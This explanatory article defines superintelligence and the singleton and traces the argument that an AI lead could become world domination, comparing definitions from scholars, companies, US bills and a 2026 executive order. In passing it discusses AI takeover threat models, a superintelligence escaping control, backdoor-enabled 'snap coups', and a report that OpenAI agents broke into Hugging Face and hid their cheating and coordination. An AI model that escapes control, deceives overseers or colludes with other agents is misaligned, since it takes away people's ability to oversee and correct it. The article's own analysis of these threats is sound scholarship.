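# Superintelligence and the singleton: what the terms mean and how they are used in debates about world order

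## Two ideas and the argument that joins them

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can control the major features of its domain and prevent threats to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring both terms into use. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics often discuss them together, because some expect the first superintelligence to take command of the world or give that command to its owners.

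"Superintelligence" describes how capable a mind is, while "singleton" describes who decides in the world, regardless of how intelligent the decider is. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons, alongside a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A superintelligence also need not rule anybody. Either condition can therefore hold without the other, which gives four combinations.

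| | No singleton | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| **No superintelligence** | The present system of sovereign states | A democratic world state, or a world dictatorship, run by ordinary humans |
| **Superintelligence** | Rival states, companies or machines, each with superintelligent abilities | A world government with sole control of superintelligent systems, or a superintelligent machine that no one can challenge |

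Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states, not that there is disorder. A system with such an authority is a hierarchy. If several independent powers remained at the top after superintelligence arrived, the outcome would be multipolar, and anarchy in this sense would continue among much stronger powers. The bottom right of the table covers very different worlds. Bostrom, for example, imagines a superintelligent singleton that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, while the inhabitants pursue their own ends.

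### How the two terms came together

Superintelligence is the older idea. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in 1959 and developed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and thought someone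 would probably do so within the twentieth century. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did not think the condition would hold. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and doubted that any government could stop it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

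In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) tried to estimate when superintelligence might arrive by comparing the processing power of computers and the human brain. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and calculated from the growth of computing power that the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. An IBM machine had passed the lower figure by October 2005, as he had forecast, but the postscript in which he reported this added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Faster hardware was evidently not enough, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

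The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom was already writing of a "singleton hypothesis" in a mailing-list post of 22 November 1998, though he was still looking for a good definition. The post hardly mentions machines. Bostrom explained that a singleton might contain many independent minds and that its distinguishing feature was global efficiency. It would avoid the wasteful race to colonise space that the economist Robin Hanson had modelled.

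Four years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) brought the two ideas together. The paper lists ways in which humanity might perish or permanently lose its potential. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. In another, a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until it far outclasses everyone else, then stops others from doing the same. Bostrom described the singleton concept separately in the 2005 note, which drew on informal remarks from 2002 and appeared in print in 2006. The note states the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom judges it more likely true than not.

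### The argument in five steps

Most of the present debate concerns one route to that outcome, which runs as follows.

1. Developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.
2. AGI speeds up AI research, and the improved systems speed it up further. This is the intelligence explosion in its current sense: rapid progress that AI systems drive by improving AI.
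3. One company or state pulls far ahead of all others.
4. Its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let the holder achieve complete world domination.
5. The holder uses that advantage to form a singleton.

Each of the argument's five steps depends on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely to be true if the earlier ones are would put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%.

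People disagree less about step 1 than they once did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

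For step 2, Bostrom's 1997 paper gave reasons that do not all depend on AI redesigning itself. A human-level system would think twice as fast on hardware that ran twice as fast. Investment would rise sharply once AI could do human work. Skills would also be copied from one machine to another without repeating the training. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already be visible in AI coding agents' work on building AI. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the case for self-improving systems soon becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Rendall and colleagues also report a more modest objection, that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. This objection allows for fast research but weakens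 the link between research and power.

The argument depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, Christiano saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional among technologies.

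*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case that proponents make for step 3. They argue that once AI systems do the research, the quality of the best system determines the pace of progress, so whoever crosses that threshold first can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. The leader's proportional advantage widens only if growth speeds up as capability rises, because two projects growing exponentially at the same rate stay in the same proportion to each other. Theft could also undo the lead, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

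Step 4 concerns armed force. Amadori and colleagues list the capabilities its supporters have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to end mutually assured destruction, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that multiplies production. The standard for a decisive advantage is demanding. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage is decisive only relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now, and domination may require safety from future as well as present attacks. The ability to destroy the world would therefore not be enough. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence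 would struggle to overcome.

Step 5 is a choice, though writers sometimes treat it as automatic. In his note, Bostrom claims only that an agency with a decisive technological lead *could* use it to keep others from catching up. The obvious method is to halt every rival AI programme by threat or force. Some who accept the first four steps hope for a milder approach, in which a coalition of democracies wins the race and then presses its rivals into a non-proliferation agreement in exchange for a share of the benefits. If the coalition could enforce the agreement on everyone indefinitely, it would be hard to distinguish from a singleton.

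All five steps could hold even if a machine, rather than people, ended up in charge. Misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend, could lead to that outcome. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

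The singleton hypothesis could be true even if the argument is wrong, because Bostrom describes political and cultural routes to a singleton that need no runaway AI. Advanced cultures might converge on the same basic values. A moral code that rewards those who follow it might spread until everyone found it prudent to join. Political support for a world authority might build slowly, or quickly after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. Bostrom also points to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations.

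### Where the main views part from the argument

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination. But it quotes heavily from the people it classifies.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine accept the argument through step 4 and expect humans to hold the advantage. They think the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. The clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to stay ahead of China. But the winning state may not be the one that holds the advantage. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the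 system, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, overrides the government that paid for it.

Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely share these expectations about the speed and reach of AI, but they predict that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, holds this view. In some versions, a single system suddenly seizes power. In others, people gradually hand over economic, political and military functions to AI, and humanity loses control without any one actor ever gaining a large lead.

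The replacement doctrine covers a wider range of opinion. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, while sovereign states and a recognisable economy survive. Many of them, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that present methods will lead to AGI soon, so they expect step 1 to come later. Others expect very rapid progress and reject only step 4. According to Amadori and colleagues, two essays by the heads of leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, take this second view.

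Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the doctrines are loose. Amodei appears under all three headings. He has written of democracies turning an AI lead into a "durable advantage", described a future of prosperity within a broadly familiar order, and put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. It is more useful to treat the doctrines as predictions than as camps, since one person can hold all three with different degrees of confidence.

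The doctrines are predictions, so they do not settle what anyone should want. Advocates of a national race generally start from the dominance doctrine and conclude that their own country must hold the advantage. Those who want to ban superintelligence generally start from the extinction doctrine, and they must also reject Vinge's claim that competition defeats every prohibition. The taxonomy has no separate category for two further positions.

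One position is support for a world authority. Its supporters can accept every step of the argument as a forecast but object to the order of events. One reason Bostrom's note gives for wanting a singleton is the danger that a single state or group will gain a decisive technological advantage and use it against the rest of humanity. Bostrom suggests that a singleton founded in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one that the winner of a race imposes. The international coordination that Amadori and colleagues recommend comes closest to this position, though states can coordinate without setting an authority above themselves.

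The other view is support for many powers. Its supporters may fully expect superintelligence, unlike most adherents of the replacement doctrine, but they deny step 3 or step 4, or think that good institutions could block those steps. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in a 2007 talk, which a participant in Grace's discussion transcribed. He reasoned that humans would be too slow to monitor superintelligent machines, but that a large population of machines could monitor one another under a constitution that each had an interest in upholding. This proposal requires the machines to remain roughly matched, so it fails if one can improve itself far beyond the others before they respond.

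Some critics object to the vocabulary before considering the steps of the argument. Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, humans cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This supports taking the danger seriously, but it does not provide the definition Fearon wanted.

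## What counts as superintelligence: scholarly, company and legal definitions

Fearon's demand for a constructive definition is easier to meet for some uses of "superintelligence" than for others. Scholars mostly define it by comparison. They specify whom the machine must outperform, on what range of tasks and by how much, and leave open how it works. Companies often omit the comparison. American politicians have proposed thresholds near human-level performance, and since September 2026 the US executive branch has used the word for every kind of AI.

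### Whom the machine has to beat

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, "however clever", in all intellectual activities. It must therefore beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, though no human being is both. It would not qualify if anyone still did better at even one intellectual activity.

Bostrom's definitions allow a superintelligence to fall short in a few fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in 1998, defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost every field. Bostrom counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. Without general wisdom and social skills, the definition would favour the things computers already do well. Most people now quote the version in his 2014 book, an intellect that greatly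 exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Fritz, a program that beat the world chess champion in 2006, does not qualify under this definition because it could only play chess. Both versions leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would be made of.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses percentiles of skilled adults to rate AI systems. A system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow systems separately from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had reached the superhuman level as a narrow system. No general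 system had reached that level, which the paper calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). The top level sets no minimum margin over humans, so a system that narrowly beat the best person at everything would get the same rating as one that far outperformed everyone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, again requires a wide margin over humans. It defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without specifying which humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction or steering. Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular result, so this definition is closer than the others to a definition of power. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception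 for problems where human performance leaves little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, uses the statement to call for a prohibition on such AI. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted that call in a draft bill on data centres.

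Under Rendall and colleagues' demanding definition, AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They place ASI far beyond that and suggest it might outclass people by as much as people outclass frogs or fieldmice.

| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
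| Bostrom (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any margin |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Vastly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering problems with room for improvement | Much |
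| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Rendall and colleagues | AGI, which already matches the most competent humans | Cognitive tasks in general | Far |

These definitions all require superintelligence to be broad, but they are much vaguer about how far it must exceed human ability, and none gives a number. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning that does, from Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". But intelligence has no unit to multiply by a thousand. IQ scores rank people against one another, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal curve, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, so there would be no one left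 to compare with long before scores reached anything like Wang's figure.

"All humans" is also ambiguous, since it can mean each person individually or everybody working together. An AI system that outperforms every individual physicist may not outperform physicists as a group, who have laboratories, divide their labour and correct mistakes. Most of the definitions in the table seem to refer to individuals, but Bostrom uses the harder comparison, with people working together, for one form of superintelligence.

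### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a week-long experiment would still take a week.

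A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It does best on work that its members can divide and do in parallel, and it improves when members are added or better organised. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

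The three forms are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others. Bostrom calls this having the same "indirect reach", according to *Superintelligence 5* (2014), an online reading group's summary of the chapter. The summary also lists the advantages he expects digital minds to have. Their components could be ten million times faster than neurons, and people could copy the minds with their skills intact, so speed and numbers would be relatively easy to add.

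On many tasks, making one worker faster helps more than adding workers. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching would be only a little quicker than one. A group also has to divide the task and put effort into communicating. The notes in *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggest that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective could do, at least as well.

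Nobody in the reading group had good evidence on how a collective's abilities grow with its size. One participant, Phil Goetz, had used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, and he blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read, or even notice, most of what others produce. Others answered that the easy discoveries had come first. A participant who worked on the material graphene said that each publishable experiment had been harder than the one before. These were informal exchanges, and counts of discoveries cannot show which explanation is right. On either account, though, a million AI researchers would achieve much less than a million times what one would.

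The collective form also makes it harder to distinguish a mind from an organisation. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he was willing to count an organisation if it exceeded present ones by a wide enough margin. His example was a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. Such a planet would not be a mind in the ordinary sense, but Bostrom thought that closer integration might eventually turn a collective into one. He did not say at what point this would happen.

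Existing organisations fall short of being minds partly because they think slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but the company contributes only procedures and incentives it worked out months or years earlier. A large team of AI agents might be less slow, because copies of one system could share memories and goals, and it could be closer to a mind than any company is. A government with millions of AI workers might also qualify as a collective superintelligence while human officials still argued over what it should do.

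### Measuring beyond the human range

Fearon's objection applies most strongly to quality superintelligence, because it would do things that people cannot do and perhaps cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues think that Fearon uses the difficulty of defining superintelligence to discount the threat. They reply that something can be hard to conceive without being improbable. This answers Fearon's inference but leaves open how anyone would recognise a superintelligence.

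A comparative definition of superintelligence can be tested wherever people can recognise a better performance than they could produce themselves. In chess, strength is measured with ratings, and if one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and people can measure a chess program's lead without understanding its plans. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no human could have found. Wisdom and political judgement have no comparable test, and the results of a grand strategy may take decades to appear.

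Fearon's objection has more force against definitions that start from unlimited power. Rendall and colleagues quote the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that an ASI would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If the word means that, superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage almost by definition, and the main dispute is whether anyone could build one. Bostrom's definition separates superintelligence from strategic advantage, since an intellect could greatly exceed human performance at every cognitive task and still be unable to find a submarine well hidden by the sea.

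### What companies mean by the word

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one to help them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends. He set no threshold of ability, so an assistant could fit the phrase without outperforming any expert. "Personal" refers to who directs the AI, so the phrase expresses a view about how power should be distributed. Zuckerberg contrasted his plan with that of others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

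Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for something narrower. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He described very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to specialise in particular domains and works within limits, and he rejected the aim of building an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. One of his examples is "medical superintelligence". That phrase is close to a contradiction under Bostrom's definition, because a system that excels only at medicine is too narrow to qualify, as Deep Fritz is. It fits better among the superhuman narrow systems of Morris and colleagues. Suleyman has a good reason for the restriction, because breadth and autonomy make an AI system hard to control. But the system he describes is not what the *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes to prohibit.

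Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, but the announcement did not define the term. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever compared what he had in mind to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who can learn any job but does not yet know how to do them all. He was describing superintelligence by its ability to learn, whereas most scholars define it by performance. Such a system would fail Bostrom's test at first but might pass it some years later without any change in its underlying design.

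### Two bills in the US Congress

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that meets three conditions together, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The system must work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill requires only parity with human performance, not the wide lead that Bostrom requires, but its conditions about autonomy and control partly offset this lower threshold.

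The exact wording of the definition matters little because S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Developers of advanced AI would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part or deployed a system without taking part.

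Wording matters far more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan in early September 2026, before its full text was available. They unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

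AGI would pass the test of ability, and so might a system well short of AGI, because a broad range of tasks can be far fewer than most tasks. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that describes the target differently, as systems that "surpass human intelligence". That describes superintelligence, whereas AGI would only need to match human intelligence, and many people who would ban superintelligence might want to keep AGI.

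The test of power also differs from the scholarly definitions because a system could meet it with a few dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks, even if it were mediocre at everything else. A system that outperformed everyone at every intellectual task might still fail the test if people kept it well contained. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence in effect includes something close to decisive strategic advantage, which is understandable in a bill about danger.

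The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. In November 2026, the magazine Reason objected that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

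The objection looks largely right. Rendall and colleagues cite several studies that found deception in current systems, and Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to hide their cheating and coordination. If one precursor is enough, some of today's leading models probably already qualify. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could still ban the most capable ones. Someone who thinks those models are already too dangerous might welcome such a ban, but should defend it as a ban on present AI, because the argument for prohibiting superintelligence does not by itself justify banning current models.

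### "Super Intelligence" as the federal name for AI

Exactly a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

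The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already covers and sets no new threshold. The Act's definition, published on the government's GovInfo service, describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films meets this definition. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out a few days before the signing that Trump's new name for AI was already a term of art.

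Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The copy of the order that Trump posted also has the signatures of six technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used the word in its older sense.

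The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, but no proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the borrowed wording to define SI. Kratsios could try to define a new class of highly capable systems or simply rename the old class. If he defined a new class, agencies would need another term for less capable systems, such as film recommenders.

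Federal usage is mixed. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an economic security initiative for the AI supply chain, calls the initiative a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu rejected the federal sense of the term in favor of the scholarly one, saying that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

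The ambiguity affects how people should read political claims. When Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call took the remark to be about AI development as a whole. A reader who knew only Bostrom's definition would think the president had endorsed a theory about the first machine to outclass humanity.

### One model and many verdicts

A system that is extraordinarily good at some things and unreliable at others is a useful test of the definitions. Suppose thousands of copies of a model work together and prove several famous open conjectures in mathematics, with a computer checking every step.

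Suppose the same model now takes an exam made up of questions that people find easy. It answers about 97% of them correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it has to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Most of its mistakes come from misreading pictures.

The definitions would classify this imaginary model as follows.

| Definition | Is the model a superintelligence? | Why |
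|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | People still do better at some intellectual activities |
| Bostrom (1998 and 2014) | No | Its lead does not extend to virtually every domain |
| Morris and colleagues | Not a general one | It is superhuman in parts of mathematics, and ordinary people beat it at some visual tasks |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No | It is not vastly better at nearly all cognitive tasks |
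| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably not | It has not shown that it can out-steer the ablest people in most of life |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | It does not outperform all humans on essentially all tasks |
| Rendall and colleagues | No | It is not far beyond AGI |
| Meta | No clear answer | Zuckerberg set no threshold |
| Microsoft | Possibly, in mathematics | Suleyman accepts superintelligence in a single domain |
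| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Unknown | Its results do not show how well it learns new jobs |
| S. 2938 | Possibly | It may match people in most domains, but it must also meet the conditions on autonomy and self-modification |
| Sanders and Casar | Probably | It matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It is AI |

The scholars reach the same verdict for different reasons. For Good, one persistent weakness in visual reasoning would disqualify the model. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that people already solve nearly as well as possible, and an exam that people find easy consists mostly of such problems. Taken literally, their definition makes the model's mistakes on the exam almost irrelevant. They would look at whether it can run a company, win an argument or carry out a long plan better than the most capable people.

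None of the definitions specifies how often a system must succeed. A mathematician can run a model a thousand times and keep the one proof that a computer accepts, but when a model controls a power grid, even a rare failure can matter. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If errors were independent, a system that was right 97% of the time would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time, and twenty in a row 54% of the time. An attempt to take over the world would take many more than twenty steps, although a capable planner could check its work and recover from some mistakes.

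The verdict may also depend on whether the system is taken to be one copy of the model or all the copies together. The imagined proofs came from thousands of copies working together, so the credit would belong to the collective more than to any one copy. The team would fit Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence if it outperformed every existing organisation across many general domains, which success in mathematics alone would not establish. The question would have practical consequences for a prosecutor under the Sanders–Casar bill. Ten thousand copies of a model the bill permits might together have abilities that no single copy has, and the bill's summary leaves open whether their developer would then have built a superintelligence.

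## What counts as a singleton, and how it differs from world government or hegemony

A singleton has one decision-making agency at the highest level, but it may contain billions of people who disagree. Whether it counts as a single agent is therefore unclear, as it is for ten thousand copies of a model that might together make one superintelligence. In the 2005 note that defines the term, Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that a set of shared values can qualify even if nobody is in charge. His concept is therefore broader than world government or empire.

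### Two powers and six forms

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton has two powers. It can prevent threats to its supremacy, whether internal or external, and it can control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton may have the power to levy a world tax without using it, so an observer trying to identify one has to ask what would happen if somebody defied it.

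A singleton's domain has to include everyone who could challenge it. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Reach depends on technology, so a regime could stop being a singleton without changing itself. For example, a remote island with a single ruler would arguably have been a singleton until the first foreign ship arrived.

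Four of the six forms of singleton in the note have an obvious decision-maker: a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a "transcending upload", meaning a copied human mind that has become superintelligent.

The other two forms, shared values and a self-enforcing moral code, have no ruler. Bostrom would count the values and everyone who held them as a single agency. Followers of the code would favor one another, so outsiders would want to join once enough people followed it and could check on each other.

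A simple calculation shows why followers need to check who obeys the code. Suppose the benefit of preferential treatment grows in proportion to the number of followers, and the burden of obeying the code equals a third of the benefit of receiving such treatment from everybody. If followers always recognise outsiders, joining is worthwhile once a third of the population has joined. If they mistake half of the outsiders for followers, joining is worthwhile only after two-thirds have joined. If they recognise fewer than a third of outsiders, it is never worthwhile. The code must also require enough of people to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a code that only forbade theft would not create a singleton.

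None of these forms has to be monolithic. The inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose the singleton's goals, and Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be rigid and meddlesome like a large human bureaucracy. *Singleton*, an entry on the LessWrong forum by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, adds that any diversity would exist within strict limits.

Some later writers use the word only for machines. Zweibelson (2023), who directs an innovation group at US Space Command, discusses a possible catastrophic war between those who have a working AI singleton and those trying to build one. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine would not yet be a singleton if its rivals could still fight such a war.

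### Reasons to expect one, and reasons not to

Bostrom's case for the singleton hypothesis begins with the historical growth of political units. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It had fewer than 200 when Wendt wrote.

If the number of political units fell from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years, it halved about every 260 years. At that pace, it would reach one in roughly 2,000 more years, whereas Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within a century. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. The last mergers could be the hardest, because two or three giant states would have far more means to resist absorption than a chiefdom had.

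Bostrom's version of the trend concerns levels of organisation, so it includes regional alliances and multinational bodies. These have multiplied even as the number of states has grown, so recent history supports his version better. But most of them depend on states for money and enforcement, and adding more does not by itself put an authority above the states.

Wendt explains the trend he describes by arguing that individuals and groups struggle for recognition, that anarchy channels this struggle into war, and that war becomes more destructive until only a world state is stable. For the military part of this argument, he draws on the political theorist Daniel Deudney, who likened states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break. Deudney concluded that security on a global scale now made sense, but did not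 think it would necessarily come about.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that human will and social construction can change very little less than everything except death. Wendt had already allowed that people could block the process for long periods and choose among many routes. The remaining dispute is whether they could refuse for ever, and neither the number of past mergers nor the destructiveness of modern weapons can settle it.

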